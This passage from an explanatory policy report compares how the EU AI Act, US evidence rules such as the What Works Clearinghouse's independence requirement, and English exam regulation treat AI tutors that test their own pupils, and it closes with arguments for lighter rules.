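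The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the maker must state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. If the maker of the percentages tutor reported how well its mastery estimates predict the pupil's next answer, the figure could be accurate and impressive, but it would still be an in-system measure. The Commission has to encourage better benchmarks. The Act itself doesn't call for a delayed test by outsiders, though a future technical standard could.

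Two other provisions are more relevant to a tutor that grades its own tests. Developers must examine their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is the right question to ask about a practice score. And if a system keeps learning after release, its maker must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This second rule would cover a tutor that retrains on its own faulty marks. It probably wouldn't cover a company whose staff use in-system scores to choose between versions, because the company, rather than the system, is learning from the scores.

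High-risk systems must record events automatically, and makers and schools must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Unless another law requires them to be kept longer, records from September could be gone before a June exam reveals a problem. Schools must also appoint competent people who can override the system's output or stop using the system. This helps with mistakes a teacher can see, but not with an error that the tutor both teaches and marks as right.

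Before release, the maker must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the current text, the maker of an education system does this itself, without a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products). The Commission can change this later, depending on how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. Authorities can also demand the maker's documents and logs. But even an independent assessor would check the system against the Act's requirements, which don't include a trial with students.

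Public schools must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. In similar cases, they may reuse an assessment by the maker.

### What the 2026 delay changed

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27 and moved them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

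The amendment left the list of education uses and the maker's self-assessment in place, but it weakened a duty that affects teachers. Organisations using AI used to have to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. This is a reasonable concession to small schools, but human oversight depends on teachers knowing when to distrust the software.

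If a tutor is on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only once its maker significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include many state schools, must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A tutor sold only to private schools could stay outside the rules indefinitely if its design hardly changed, although few AI products stay the same for long.

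### The American rules on evidence

The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that reviews education research, has the clearest rule against tests that favour the product. A study fails its review unless at least one result comes from a test that isn't over-aligned with the product. The Clearinghouse's example of an over-aligned test is one that uses the product's reading passages or vocabulary when the comparison group never saw them. Familiarity with the test's format can also count as an unfair advantage.

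There is an exception for material that pupils can only learn by being taught it, such as the alphabet. This makes sense, since otherwise no test could cover what a program teaches. But a maker could argue that pupils have to be taught its way of setting out percentage problems, and the leaders of the review team would have to decide whether the exception applies.

Under a separate rule in What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025), a result from a "nonindependent" test can't be a main finding for mathematics, broad achievement tests or most reading outcomes. A test that a developer creates to accompany its own program is always nonindependent when researchers use it to evaluate that program. The 2020 i-Ready result couldn't be a main finding under this rule, because Curriculum Associates measured it with its own Diagnostic. The rule doesn't cover science, computing or writing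 quality, so a coding tutor's own test could still provide the main finding if reviewers didn't consider it over-aligned.

The Clearinghouse also treats results from state records as independent, because state tests are typically not written for one program. Idaho's reading test is harder to classify because its supplier also sells a tutor. The rule about developers' own tests should take priority in that case, but a reviewer who saw only "state test" in a paper could miss the connection.

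Nobody has to submit a study to the Clearinghouse before selling software. Its reviews matter more when federal money depends on evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal school law since 2015, defines four tiers:

1. Strong evidence requires at least one well-run randomised experiment.
2. Moderate evidence requires at least one well-run comparison without random assignment.
3. Promising evidence requires at least one sound correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users.
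4. The lowest tier requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit, plus continuing efforts to study the effects.

The first three tiers require a statistically significant benefit. Some federal money for improving struggling schools can pay only for programs in those tiers, while several other federal funding programs accept the fourth. A district spending its own money can usually buy a tutor with no evidence of benefit. The law's definitions require better "student outcomes" but don't specify who must write the test, so the Clearinghouse provides most of the protection against tests that favor the product. Other review services exist, but Education Week reported in 2024 that they had no consistent standard for calling a program "evidence-based", so a company can advertise whichever rating suits it.

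The Clearinghouse belongs to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. In 2025 the Department eliminated 170 of the institute's 192 staff and ended 108 contracts, according to GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by the federal government's auditors. The institute has since hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off, and it still has no strategic plan. One of the cancelled contracts, worth $23.3 million, was for helping the people who evaluate federally funded projects. It lasted less than a month, according to the institute's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* (2025).

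The Clearinghouse is still operating, but its future is less certain. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and New Study Reviews Available* counts 271 new study reviews since October 2025, and the Clearinghouse is piloting language models in its review process. According to Education Week, Amber Northern, an adviser to the Department, delivered a report in February 2026 calling for an overhaul of the institute. The report recommended limiting the Clearinghouse to practice guides and tools, according to the Council for Exceptional Children. Practice guides cover teaching methods, not branded products, so schools might no longer get an official verdict on a particular tutor. AERA's *Reimagining IES Report Offers Recommendations for “Relevance and Renewal”* describes the next steps as unclear.

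### England and the separation of teaching from examining

In January 2025, England's Department for Education published its expectations for generative AI products in schools. They included filtering, monitoring, data protection and testing, and a revision a year later added pupils' cognitive development. The expectations are guidance, so their effect depends mostly on whether schools refuse to buy products that don't meet them.

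A supplier can meet a standard on cognitive development through design, for example by having the tutor offer hints before answers. That is worth doing, but in the Turkish trial hints only prevented harm, so good design isn't evidence that a product improves learning.

The government also announced in January 2026 that it would develop AI tutoring tools with teachers and make them available to schools by the end of 2027. A gradual rollout would make a randomised trial fairly easy. The companies ran the trial of Google's LearnLM in British schools themselves, so it doesn't replace an independent trial.

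England is much stricter about examinations. Ofqual, the exam regulator, said in 2024 that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work in the qualifications it regulates, though exam boards can use it to check human marking. Boards must also take all reasonable steps to keep anyone with a personal interest in a result from assessing it. If they can't, someone else must scrutinise the marking. When teachers mark their own pupils' coursework, for instance, the board typically re-marks a sample.

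The pandemic showed how much this separation can matter. When the UK cancelled its main school exams in 2020 and 2021, teachers' judgements largely determined the grades. The share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 45% in 2021. It was back to about 27% in 2023, after exams had returned and regulators had restored the old standard. Many pupils could plausibly have earned either of two grades, and a teacher can raise the average without being dishonest by giving each of them the benefit of the doubt. The maker of an AI tutor has the same reason to grade generously and also has a product to sell.

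Having separate examiners doesn't guarantee that scores reflect learning. Kentucky's teachers didn't write the state test, yet scores on it rose far more than pupils' reading improved. The separation is also incomplete in England, where Pearson owns an exam board and publishes textbooks for that board's courses. Still, an English school can't award A-levels to its own pupils, whereas the EU's AI Act would let one company teach a course, test the students and assess its own compliance.

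### The case for lighter rules

Outside tests are expensive because detecting a modest gain takes hundreds of pupils. Large companies can afford these tests more easily than small companies with cheap products, so a strict rule could protect large companies from better newcomers. In response to such concerns, EU lawmakers extended simplified paperwork to medium-sized firms.

Critics also doubt that official reviews are worthwhile. *What Is a Valid Scientific Study* (2014), from an institute that promotes a particular teaching programme, argued that the Clearinghouse rejects most research and that its selection adds no value to estimates of a curriculum's impact. The institute has an obvious interest in the answer, but the question is fair. But the argument is about the Clearinghouse's standards as a whole, and the evidence that developers' own tests give larger effects supports at least the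 rule on independence.

Speed is a stronger objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Getting ‘What Works’ in Education into the Hands of Teachers and Students* reports a widespread belief that the federal research agency moves too slowly for practitioners. Slow testing is a bigger problem for software. Khan Academy ran about 20 experiments on Khanmigo. If each had needed an outside test after a four-week delay, and Khan Academy had waited for each result before trying the next change, the delays alone would have taken about 80 weeks. Pupils would have spent that time with an older and possibly worse tutor. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change, but a much weaker one against testing the whole product once a year.

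There is also little proof that requiring evidence improves learning. In early 2025, a society of education researchers asked some members for examples of federally funded research that had made a real difference to schools. Tyler and Drew report in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* that there were hardly any, although the institute had been spending nearly $800 million a year. This is discouraging, but it may reflect how schools choose products more than it reflects the trials. A trial that persuades a district not to buy a useless product also produces no success story to report.

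A government could test whether certification works. It could require districts chosen at random to get an outside evaluation before they buy a tutor, and let the others buy as they do now. If pupils in the chosen districts did no better on a common exam after a few years than pupils elsewhere, the case for lighter rules would be much stronger.
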